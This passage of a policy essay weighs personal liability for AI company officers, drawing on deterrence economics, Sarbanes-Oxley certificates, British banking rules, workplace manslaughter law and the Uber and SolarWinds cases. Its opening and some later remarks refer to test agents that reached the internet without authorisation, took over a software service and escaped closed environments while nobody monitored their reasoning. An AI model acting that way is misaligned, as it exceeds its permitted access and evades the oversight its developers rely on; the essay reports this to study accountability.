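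According to OpenAI, different people knew about different warning signs. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in May. The staff on call in June had traced a message board to ExploitGym. The leaders of the July response knew that agents had taken over a software service, and others must have known that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning. Someone who knew all this would have had strong grounds for keeping the tests closed on July 7, but the published accounts do not identify such a person.

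The problem is clearest with the certificate, because the state could have received a false one without anyone committing perjury. If an officer had certified on June 30 that the company kept its test agents off the internet, the statement would have been false, and the team that noticed the internet access in May could have told her so. She would still have had a good defence to perjury if she had asked her staff and believed their answer. The team's members knew the truth but would have signed nothing, so they would not have committed perjury either.

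When the defendant is a company, American courts sometimes solve this problem by adding its employees' knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals that a customer made by cashing several cheques at once. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. Other courts are more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, another appeals court refused to let the government combine pieces of innocent knowledge to prove that a company had knowingly made a false claim.

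No such rule exists for individuals. A court can't convict the executive of recklessness by adding what the May team knew to what she knew. Wilful blindness seldom substitutes for the missing knowledge either. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that a wilfully blind person must believe that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoid learning it. An executive whose teams communicate badly has done neither, unless she arranged the poor communication to protect herself.

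Rules based on negligence or reasonable steps work better here because they let a court consider what someone should have found out. But a named officer also needs a definite moment at which to ask. The law could require her to collect written reports from the security, monitoring and research teams before restarting a test that had caused a security incident. If the reports mentioned the message board, she would know about it. If she restarted the test without them, the regulator could penalise her for that decision without reconstructing what dozens of people knew. OpenAI's plan to specify who can approve a restart is a step in this direction, but it is company policy and carries no legal penalty.

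Written reports would have limits, because staff can pass on a fact without recognising its importance. In May, an agent's note asking for a missing file might have seemed merely odd, and large companies receive many false alarms. A court would have to judge the officer by what the reports would have meant to a competent person on July 7, before anyone had heard of the break-in.

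## Whether personal penalties deter

A penalty deters someone if she expects to lose more by breaking a rule than she gains. Economists usually calculate the expected loss by multiplying the amount she would pay to avoid the penalty by the probability that she will receive it. This is a crude account of how people decide, but it helps to explain why personal penalties might deter AI executives and why some of the proposed ones probably would not.

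### Why a fine on the company may not be enough

A company cannot pay more than it has, which limits how much financial penalties can deter it. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a system that could do $2 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose at most $500 billion, so the other $1.5 trillion gives them no additional financial reason to prevent the damage. A larger fine would not help, because the company could not pay it. If a company did have to pay for all the harm it caused, it would have a strong reason to prevent that harm, and there might be little need to punish its staff.

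Even when the company can pay, its shareholders bear the cost, and most of them had no part in the decision. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) points out that managers of publicly traded companies carry much of the burden of preventing wrongdoing but are not directly liable for what the company owes. A chief technology officer who delays a launch for a month of tests has to explain the delay now. If she skips the tests and the company is fined five years later, she may already have sold her shares and left.

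The fine may also be too small for shareholders to mind. Coffee (2022) argues that American courts impose penalties that companies easily absorb, and that even record fines seldom affect the share price. He also says companies rarely report their own misconduct, although the law rewards them for doing so.

These arguments apply less well to a founder who owns much of her company. If she holds a tenth of the shares, a $10 billion fine costs her about $1 billion. But a successful launch could earn her far more, and if the company goes bankrupt, she loses only her shares, no matter how much harm the company caused.

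### When a personal penalty adds something

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which a company wants its employee to be careful but cannot punish her enough to ensure it. An accident would do $500,000 of harm, and the company would have to pay for all of it. The probability of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if she takes care. Taking care requires effort equivalent to a $2,000 loss for her and reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is worthwhile for society.

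The company cannot watch her work and can at most withhold her pay of about $32,000 after an accident. Carelessness raises her chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which costs her about $970 on average. She is careless because it saves her $2,000, which is more than she expects to lose.

Suppose the state can also fine her $100,000 after an accident, perhaps because it can threaten to jail her if she doesn't pay. Carelessness then costs her about $4,000 on average, so she takes care. The company has to pay her roughly $1,000 more to accept the risk of a fine, but in this example it is still better off, because its total cost per unit falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct her fine from what the company owes, which would reduce its cost to $37,000. Otherwise the company would pay for the same harm twice, in damages and in higher wages.

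Polinsky and Shavell would use prison only where fines cannot produce enough care, because prisons are expensive and society loses the prisoner's work. They also recommend holding the company strictly liable, so that its prices reflect the harm it does, but punishing employees only for negligence. An employee who can avoid the penalty by meeting a clear standard has a stronger reason to meet it than one who may be punished anyway. If every employee meets the standard, the threat of prison deters carelessness without anyone being imprisoned. This argument supports the negligence-based offences for officers more than it supports personal strict liability. It also assumes that courts can tell who was careful. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if courts often make mistakes, employees may take too much care or avoid useful work.

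The example fits some staff at a frontier developer better than others. An engineer there may hold shares worth millions of dollars that she forfeits if the company fires her. Her employer can therefore already threaten her with a loss much larger than a year's pay, and may not need the state's help if it wants her to be careful.

The case is stronger for an executive whose company wants her to take the risk, but Polinsky and Shavell's example doesn't cover that situation, and their solution can fail in it. If employers pay staff for bearing the risk of a fine, a company that gains $500 million by launching early can afford to compensate its chief technology officer for an expected fine of $20 million. A ban on indemnification would not stop this, because the company could pay her a large bonus for launching on time without mentioning the fine. Prison is harder to offset with pay, which is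 probably the best economic argument for including it.

Arlen and Kraakman explain that personal penalties cannot replace company liability because employees are often too poor to pay for the harm they do, the company can often identify the culprit more cheaply than the state can, and people do not always respond rationally to the threat of punishment. Company liability gives the employer a reason to supervise its staff, which is usually more effective than waiting for a prosecutor to find out what they did. ProMarket's introduction to more recent work by Jennifer Arlen and Lewis Kornhauser warns that deterrence is weaker where a company is liable only for the acts of its board or senior managers.

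Company liability can discourage supervision if a company pays the same penalty whether or not it looked for wrongdoing, because each offence it discovers and reports adds to the total it must pay. Arlen and Kraakman would set a high penalty and reduce it for companies that monitor their staff, investigate and report. A frontier developer that searched its old logs for escaped agents and told the victims would then pay less than one that never looked. They were writing mainly about intentional wrongdoing, but they expected the basic structure to suit accidents under strict liability too.

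### A $20 million launch

In a hypothetical case, a manager would gain $20 million if her company shipped a model a month early, before finishing the safety tests. Shipping early would create a 2% chance of serious harm. If the harm occurred, there would be a 10% chance that a court would convict her, because prosecutors would struggle to prove what she knew.

The chance that she ships early and is convicted is 2% of 10%, or 0.2%. Her expected loss would equal her $20 million gain only if the penalty were as bad for her as losing $10 billion ($20 million divided by 0.002). Ordinary punishments fall far short of that. If she would pay $10 million to avoid each year in prison, the 20-year maximum in the Sanders bill would be as bad for her as losing $200 million, a fiftieth of what is needed.

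Now suppose the law requires a safety certificate, and she can ship early only by falsely certifying that the company has finished the tests. An auditor catches such lies 30% of the time, and she is convicted whenever she is caught, whether or not the model harms anyone. To deter her, the penalty now needs to be only as bad for her as losing about $67 million. California's maximum perjury sentence of four years would be as bad as losing $40 million. If a conviction also cost her $30 million in shares and future earnings, the total would be just enough to deter her.

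The table adds two variations.

| Offence | Chance of conviction | Weight needed to offset $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm, with a conviction in one case out of ten | 0.2% | $10 billion |
| Causing harm, with a conviction every time | 2% | $1 billion |
| False certificate, detected 30% of the time | 30% | $67 million |
| False certificate, detected 90% of the time | 90% | $22 million |

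Better prosecutors reduce the first figure by at most a factor of ten, because 98% of early launches do no harm and lead to no case. The certificate has a much greater effect because it makes the manager punishable for something she does every time she ships early. A ban on large training runs without a charter would have the same advantage, as would a duty to collect written reports before restarting a dangerous test.

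But the certificate deters her only from lying. If she can legally report that the tests are unfinished and launch anyway, she will do that and keep the $20 million. The legislature must therefore also forbid the early launch, or give a regulator the power to stop it when she reports a problem.

### What the calculation leaves out

The manager responds to the risks as she perceives them, which may differ from the real ones. If she thinks the chance of harm is 0.5%, the penalty for causing harm would have to be equivalent to a $40 billion loss to deter her. People who build a product and believe in it are likely to underestimate its risks. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* also cites research showing that would-be offenders mostly underestimate their chances of being caught, but that research is on street crime, and an executive with lawyers may judge the odds better. Arlen and Kraakman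 cite evidence that people respond more to a likely small penalty than to an unlikely large one, even when the expected loss is the same. If the same is true of executives, the gap between the two offences is even wider than the table shows.

Several factors make a manager easier to deter. Most people dislike risk and would accept a sure loss to avoid a small chance of ruin. A criminal investigation is unpleasant even if it ends without a charge. The manager may also have a conscience, or care what her colleagues think of her. But she may sincerely believe that her company is more careful than its rivals and that the world will be safer if it launches first. A penalty then has to outweigh that belief as well as the money she would make from the launch.

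Much of her $20 million gain from launching early may depend on beating a rival that is about to launch. If the same law makes the rival's managers wait for their tests too, she loses less by waiting for hers. If her gain then falls to $5 million, the weight needed for the false certificate falls to about $17 million. A personal penalty can therefore work better when it applies to every serious competitor at once, and worse when an important competitor is in a country that doesn't enforce it.

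The penalty in this calculation is also meant to stop every early launch, although some might do more good than harm. Economists often set the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, a formula that FindLaw traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If the harm in the example were $200 million, the penalty would be $2 billion. The manager's expected penalty would then equal the expected harm, $4 million, and she would still ship early. That would be the right result if her $20 million reflected a benefit to society. But a bonus for beating a rival partly reflects business taken from that rival, which benefits society little, so a penalty based only on harm can be too low in a race.

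The formula fails for a catastrophe that leaves no working court. The probability of conviction afterwards is zero, so no penalty, however heavy, can make up for it. The manager would presumably die or suffer with everyone else, and if that prospect does not deter her, the threat of prison afterwards will not either. A personal penalty can help prevent such a catastrophe only if it applies earlier, to a skipped test, a false report or a forbidden training run. The same reasoning applies to lesser disasters that destroy the evidence or that nobody can trace to a particular model.

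### Reviews of corporate crime deterrence

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime deterrence and sorted them into four groups: new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of several measures. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect. Regulatory policy reduced offending by companies, but the result varied with the type of study. Only the combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

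*Corporate Crime Deterrence*, an earlier report by the same team (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), gives separate figures for individuals. Eleven estimates of the correlation between punishment and offending averaged 0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14. Zero means no relationship, and a positive number means that punishment goes with less crime. Even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that differences in punishment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in offending. Six estimates that compared groups of people gave a similarly small result. Five estimates for combined measures averaged 0.096, which was just statistically significant.

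These results are weak evidence that punishment fails. The intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit, and most of the studies compared people or companies at a single time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. For example, inspectors may punish more where offending is already worse, which would hide any deterrent effect. Other problems exaggerate the deterrent effect. Some studies asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, and studies based on self-reports generally found more deterrence than those based on official records. Simpson and colleagues also found stronger effects in older studies and in those with weaker designs.

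The team's conclusions about inspections changed between 2014 and 2016. In 2014, Simpson and colleagues found a consistent benefit from regulatory policy only among individuals, based on four estimates, while the 2016 article found a significant benefit only among companies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues research on public policy, reports low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

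The reviews also define corporate crime very broadly, including price-fixing, pollution, unsafe workplaces and missing paperwork. Most of these happen often enough for a company to learn what it can get away with, but frontier developers cannot learn this about a disaster that has never happened. The finding about combined measures is more applicable to them. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend consistent inspections with some cooperation and education, and a regulator with only a few frontier developers to supervise could inspect each of them far more often than environmental agencies can inspect factories. The reviews give little reason to expect that a new criminal offence would deter much without such inspections.

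### Bankers in New England

The best historical evidence that personal liability makes managers more careful comes from a change in marriage law. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a husband generally controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could take much of it. At different times, the states passed laws that protected the property of women who married afterwards. A banker who married after his state changed its law could therefore run a risky bank while part of his household's wealth was safe.

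Koudijs and colleagues compared banks whose managers had married before these laws with banks whose managers had married after them. The second group borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression from 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the law had reduced the banker's liability most, which makes it harder to attribute them to other traits of the men who married later, such as youth or ambition, though it doesn't rule that out. The study also found no sign that the reduced liability had increased local business investment, which would have been one argument for reducing it.

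The result is encouraging for supporters of personal liability because it is based on what the people who ran the banks did, not what they said they would do. Their liability was also financial, so if moderate changes in the financial risk to their households altered how they lent, prison may not always be necessary to deter them.

But these bankers faced a more certain penalty than an AI executive would. Bank failures were a familiar danger, and shareholders in a failed national bank, including its managers, could owe its creditors up to the face value of their shares, without the creditors having to prove recklessness. The bankers also had no modern directors' insurance. An AI executive whose employer covers her damages is more like the banker who married after the law, because her household's wealth is protected when she takes risks. The study therefore supports a penalty that she must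 pay herself and that follows fairly automatically from a breach. It provides much less evidence about long prison sentences that courts would rarely impose.

### Certified accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial reports, which makes it the closest large-scale precedent for a safety certificate. Section 302 covers the accuracy of the reports and the company's internal controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it through civil cases. Section 906 makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements, with a maximum penalty of 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Business Crimes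 Bulletin (2002). If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

Early studies looked at share prices. In the summer of 2002, shortly before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 of the largest American companies to swear to their accounts. If investors had thought that the oath made the accounts more reliable, the shares of companies that complied should have risen. A 2007 study by the finance scholars Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no such reaction. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a small rise in the share prices of 42 bank holding companies, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's loans especially hard to judge. Share prices reflect what investors thought of the certificates, so neither result is direct evidence about executives' honesty. Investors may already have known which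 executives to distrust.

A 2008 study by the accounting scholars Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys comes closer to measuring conduct. They estimated how far managers at American public companies used accounting judgments to improve reported profits between 1987 and 2005. This practice increased until 2002 and then fell. But after 2002, managers more often used business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions are usually legal, and the resulting accounts can be accurate.

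The certificates may have contributed to the fall after 2002, but the Act also changed the rules for auditors and audit committees, and the scandals had frightened executives. The switch to other methods is the more useful lesson for AI. If an officer has to certify that her company ran a list of tests, she has a strong reason to run them but little reason to look for dangers they don't cover. She might even prefer a test that the model is sure to pass.

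Some scholars doubted the certificates from the start. Romano (2004) thought existing research gave little support to the Act's main corporate governance rules. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a 2003 law review comment, argued instead that Congress should have gone further and made executive recklessness a crime.

The authorities have rarely used their new powers against the most prominent executives. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) reports a study of more than two decades of SEC enforcement under section 302, which found that the overwhelming majority of cases named officers of smaller companies. According to the study, the SEC has not pursued false certifications as a securities regulator should. There could also be few cases because the rule deters officers from lying, but that would explain the concentration among smaller companies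 only if officers of large ones were much more honest.

The best-known criminal case is that of Richard Scrushy, who founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. A grand jury indicted him in 2003 on many charges, including three under section 906. Five of the company's former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified that he knew about the fraud, but in June 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted him of all charges.

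The certificates didn't help the prosecutors, because they still had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false. Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer quoted in the New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, called the charge "just another variation" on the accusation that the chief executive had committed fraud. If the jury had believed that Scrushy knew, it would probably have convicted him of the older offences too. In 2009 a judge in a civil suit, where the standard of proof was lower, found that he had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

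Prosecutors had more success against other executives without section 906. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom received 25 years in prison for fraud he committed before the Act existed. The Congressional Research Service (2006) lists many other charges and guilty pleas from the same period, including the case against John Rigas, founder of the cable company Adelphia. Executives who feared prison in 2005 may therefore have feared a fraud prosecution like Ebbers's more than a charge over the certificates they signed.

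A frontier AI certificate would add more to existing law than section 906 did. Prosecutors can usually charge executives who lie about profits with fraud under other laws, but no general law forbids an AI company to skip its own safety tests, and a lie to a regulator about them may not defraud anyone of money. A prosecution over a false certificate could still fail, as Scrushy's acquittal suggests, because a jury may refuse to believe subordinates who testify against their chief executive in return for lighter sentences. In the invented example, an auditor's discovery of a false certificate always led to a conviction. If it did so only half the time, the weight needed would rise from $67 million to $133 million.

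### Senior managers in British banks

The British regime for senior managers relies on a regulator instead of juries and has covered banks for more than ten years. In December 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority published an evaluation based on industry surveys and interviews. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved.

This is weak evidence that bankers take fewer bad risks, though it is better than a finding that they ignore the rules. The regulator was evaluating its own policy by asking firms that it supervises, and a bank is unlikely to report that its managers have learned nothing. The evaluation also had no comparison group, because the regime took effect for all banks on the same day in 2016. Britain had tightened other rules after the financial crisis, including those on capital and bonuses, so even a clear fall in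 misconduct would be hard to attribute to the regime.

Regulators have published few penalties against senior managers under the regime. The first came in May 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. Such penalties were still very rare when TSB's Carlos Abarca was fined almost five years later. Judged only by the probability of a penalty multiplied by its severity, the regime should hardly deter anyone.

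The regime may still work, because the approval process and the statements of responsibilities put pressure on managers long before any fine. A manager who knows which failures she will have to explain may check her department more carefully to avoid an embarrassing meeting with the regulator. Little of this would show up in a count of fines. This pressure would explain why firms report changes in behaviour despite so few penalties, although they might also report changes to please the regulator.

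The government has focused on the regime's administrative burden. In July 2025 it proposed reforms intended to halve that burden on firms while keeping the principle that senior managers answer for their areas. This suggests that the government values the principle, but it doesn't show what effect the principle has.

Of the precedents with a regulator, the banking regime applies best to frontier AI. Like banking, frontier AI would have a few large firms, and supervisors could get to know the responsible managers. But bank supervisors constantly see small failures, such as payment delays and bad loans, and can use them to judge a manager long before her bank collapses. An AI regulator would need similar information from near misses and failed tests. It would also need enough experts to question a chief scientist about her model, and we cannot tell from the regime's record in banking whether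 a government could recruit them.

### Deaths at work

Workplace manslaughter laws punish carelessness that leads to death, so they look like a close model for a crime of negligent AI development. The Australian Capital Territory introduced such a law in 2004, and several other Australian states and territories have done so since 2017. Slabe says that the offences he worked on exposed employers to fines in the tens of millions and officers to long prison sentences. He offers them as proof that reform is possible but gives no evidence that they have reduced deaths.

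There seems to be no good study that isolates the effect of personal penalties. Safe Work Australia's figures show that the country's rate of fatal injuries at work roughly halved between 2007 and the late 2010s and has changed fairly little since, but most of that fall came before most of Australia's industrial manslaughter laws. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act of 2007 cannot settle the question either, because it applies only to organisations.

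Even if a law made work safer, its effect would be hard to detect in the statistics. Suppose a state has about 50 deaths at work each year. Chance alone will often move that number up or down by seven. If a new offence prevented a tenth of the deaths, the fall of five would be smaller than this ordinary variation, and researchers would need many years of data to detect it. By then employers would have bought new machinery and some dangerous industries would have shrunk, so it would be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the law.

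The convictions follow the same pattern as the SEC's cases. Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small electrical repair business, was the first individual convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland. A generator fell from a forklift he was driving and killed a man. In 2022 the court sentenced him to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. Owen was both the manager and the person doing the work, so the prosecution did not have to trace a decision through several departments. Convicting the chief executive of a mining company over an accident at one of its sites would be much harder, and a frontier developer is more like the mining company.

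The evidence on ordinary safety inspections is much better. A 2012 study by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the regulator chose at random, the inspections are the most likely explanation for these reductions.

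Publicity can also deter. A 2020 article by Johnson studied press releases that the federal safety regulator issued when its penalty against a workplace exceeded a certain amount. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release.

These two studies concern companies and modest penalties, so they are not evidence for imprisoning executives. They suggest that regulators can change behaviour by making violations likely to be discovered and made public. For frontier AI, random inspections could check whether test environments are really closed and whether monitors are running. The results could also help judge a new liability law. If inspectors visited every frontier developer several times a year, they could compare the number of unmonitored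 tests before and after officers became personally liable for them. Counting AI catastrophes would not work, since even a bad law might be followed by decades without one.

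## Chilling effects on research, recruitment and candour

A chilling effect occurs when fear of liability deters people from lawful and useful conduct. Opponents of individual liability predict that staff would abandon useful work, take jobs elsewhere, stop writing down risks and keep quiet about incidents. Inspectors can check whether a test environment is closed, for example, but they need the developer's staff to explain how an AI agent got out of it, and staff who fear prosecution may say nothing. So far there is little evidence that liability drives many people out of a profession, but rather more evidence that it changes what they put in writing.

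### Start-ups, open models and safety research

Critics of California's SB 1047 said it would frighten small developers. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed the bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a model (trained an existing one further), whatever the cost. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) disputes both claims, because the final bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune.

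A size threshold like this exempts small start-ups from the law, but the exemption only helps if the founders know about it. Someone who believed Y Combinator's warning about jail might have dropped a project that the law would not have covered. The threshold also reduces deterrence somewhat, because a ten-person company can build a dangerous agent on someone else's model, and its founders would then face only the older laws on hacking, endangerment and negligence.

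The worry about open models is harder to answer. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can no longer switch it off or update its safeguards. Li thought the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, and the legislature responded by limiting it to models still under the developer's control. Even so, Brookings accepts that the bill could have made open release more difficult. It notes that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

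An officer who approves an open release knows that somebody will remove the safeguards. If the law punishes recklessness, she cannot claim ignorance and has to argue that the model is not very dangerous without safeguards, or that its benefits justify the danger. A cautious officer might keep a useful model closed to avoid having to make that argument. A legislature could exempt open releases, but an officer could then escape liability for a dangerous model by releasing it openly.

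Liability has driven useful products off the market. In the 1980s, parents sued the makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund that largely replaced the suits. Those suits were against companies, and the threatened damages were large compared with what the vaccine earned. A frontier model is expected to earn far more, so its developer is less likely to withdraw it.

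Safety research earns little directly and often requires staff to run models with their safeguards off. An engineer who can be prosecuted for a test that goes wrong, but not for skipping the test, has a reason to skip it. The usual reply is to exempt good-faith research. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But people can call almost anything research, as Uber's security team did. An exemption limited to tests that a manager approved in advance and somebody monitored throughout would be harder to abuse.

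### Competition with China and the market for staff

At the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, several Republicans warned against falling behind China. Senator Rick Scott said that "we've got to continue to be competitive with AI", according to Roll Call. Senator Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because "we're not going to see China pause", as Liu reports. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared the concern and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place".

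Neither Scott nor Ernst was discussing individual liability in particular. Their argument is a serious objection to the Sanders bill, which would imprison people for continuing work during an American pause, but a poor one to punishing false safety certificates. Telling the truth takes an officer little time and is enough to avoid that crime.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents "go crazy" in its economy. China already fines individual staff for serious failures of network security, so an engineer would not escape personal liability by moving there. However, the government could punish agent escapes harshly and still urge its companies to train models as fast as they can, so Gallego's point does not settle Ernst's concern about pace.

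Some of the best evidence that liability affects where people work comes from medicine. A 2005 study by Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker compared American states that directly limited malpractice damages with states that did not. Three years after a state adopted the limits, its supply of doctors had grown by about 3.3% more than in states without them. The effect was modest, and doctors can move to another state more easily than AI researchers can find another frontier developer.

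Chief information security officers (CISOs), who run companies' defences against hackers, are a closer comparison. IT Brew's *CISOs and former CISOs getting liability chills* (2024) reported, based on comments from people in the industry, that fear of liability was leading many CISOs to leave the job or refuse it. Jim Routh, a former CISO, complained that competent people were "choosing not to do the job".

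Surveys show widespread concern about personal liability among security leaders, but they do not show that it drives many people away from the role. The security company BlackFog surveyed 400 IT decision makers in the United States and Britain, according to BetaNews' *70 percent of cybersecurity leaders worry about personal liability*. Seven in ten said that stories about personal liability had worsened their opinion of the role, but only 15% thought it would deter people from becoming security officers. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), 78% of 650 security officers were concerned about their own liability, up from 56% a year earlier. All 650 still held the job, so the survey excluded anyone who had quit. Both surveys come from companies that sell security products and so have some commercial interest in customers being worried.

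For a frontier developer, the greater danger may be that liability deters the most careful candidates. Someone who understands how much can go wrong is more likely to turn down a job as head of safety testing than someone who has not thought about it. A legislature can reduce this problem by making managers liable only for decisions they have the power to make, and by letting employers pay managers' legal costs even if they may not pay their fines. Covering legal costs slightly weakens deterrence, however, because it gives managers less to fear from an investigation.

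Some security officers think their colleagues worry too much about liability. In CyberScoop's *SolarWinds CISO says security execs are ‘nervous’ about individual liability*, Michael Adams, Zoom's chief information security officer, says that an officer who often worries about indemnification is "probably missing something else".

### Joe Sullivan and Uber's concealed breach

The two cases that frightened security officers most involved very different conduct. Joe Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over an earlier data breach. He gave evidence to the FTC about Uber's data security. In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's stored data in much the same way as in the earlier breach and took the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

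Sullivan and his team did not tell the FTC about the breach. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), they tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. Sullivan then approved statements telling the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, though the breach had shown that some of it was not. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing.

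A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*) and a $50,000 fine (ITPro, *Threat of personal liability has CISOs sweating*). The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (*Order List*).

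Sullivan was convicted for concealing the breach, not for failing to stop the hackers. The precedent does not threaten a security officer who reports the same kind of breach, so it ought to encourage reporting. Supporters of liability can therefore propose punishing only concealment. That would spare engineers who make honest mistakes, but it would greatly weaken deterrence, because an officer could approve a reckless release and avoid all personal penalties by promptly reporting the damage.

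Existing law would not cover every concealment by a frontier developer. The kind of obstruction charged in the Uber case requires a pending federal proceeding, and the FTC was already investigating Uber. Misprision requires a completed felony, and the people who hacked Uber intended to break in. If an AI agent breaks into a company without anyone intending it, there may be no felony to conceal. A manager who hid the evidence before any federal investigation began might commit neither crime. A legislature that wanted to punish such concealment would need to create a new offence.

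### Tim Brown and the SEC

Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a company whose products many governments and businesses use to manage their networks. The updates gave them access to at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and Tim Brown, its top security official, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences. The SEC quoted Brown's internal presentations, including a 2018 warning that critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state".

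In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case but kept the claim about a security statement on SolarWinds' website, which the SEC said contradicted what Brown knew from inside the company. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle. They never completed the settlement, and on November 20, 2025 they asked the court to end the case, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

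The dismissal prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again. But the SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), calls it an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The dismissal is therefore not a ruling that Brown did nothing wrong, and another security officer cannot rely on it.

The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *Resisting Hindsight Bias* (2023) objected that the SEC was judging an officer's good-faith decisions after an attack had shown which ones mattered. This is a fair objection to rules based on carelessness. It is less convincing against the claim that survived, because a court needs no hindsight to compare a public statement with what its author had read at the time.

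American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that the industry also feared the SEC would discourage security officers from documenting weaknesses. Brown described a similar effect at a cyber law conference. According to CyberScoop, he recalled wondering after the hack, "Can I expose this deficiency?", and said that for a time he spent a fifth of his attention on liability instead of on protecting the company. His account is believable, though as a defendant he had a reason to complain.

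### What people stop writing down

Companies were already limiting what their staff wrote down before these two cases, mostly because customers and shareholders sue after data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, security specialists and insurance professionals about how companies respond to attacks. Lawyers often direct the response so that the company can claim legal privilege over the findings and keep them out of court. Lawyers also restrict the documents that employees and outside consultants produce, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022).

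Lawyers also interfere before attacks. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some lawyers told the researchers they tried to keep risk assessments from showing glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels. A company that does this loses information it needs to prevent the next attack. Woods told The Stack that the practice is much less common in Britain, where suits over breaches matter less. That comparison suggests litigation is a cause, although the two countries differ in other ways.

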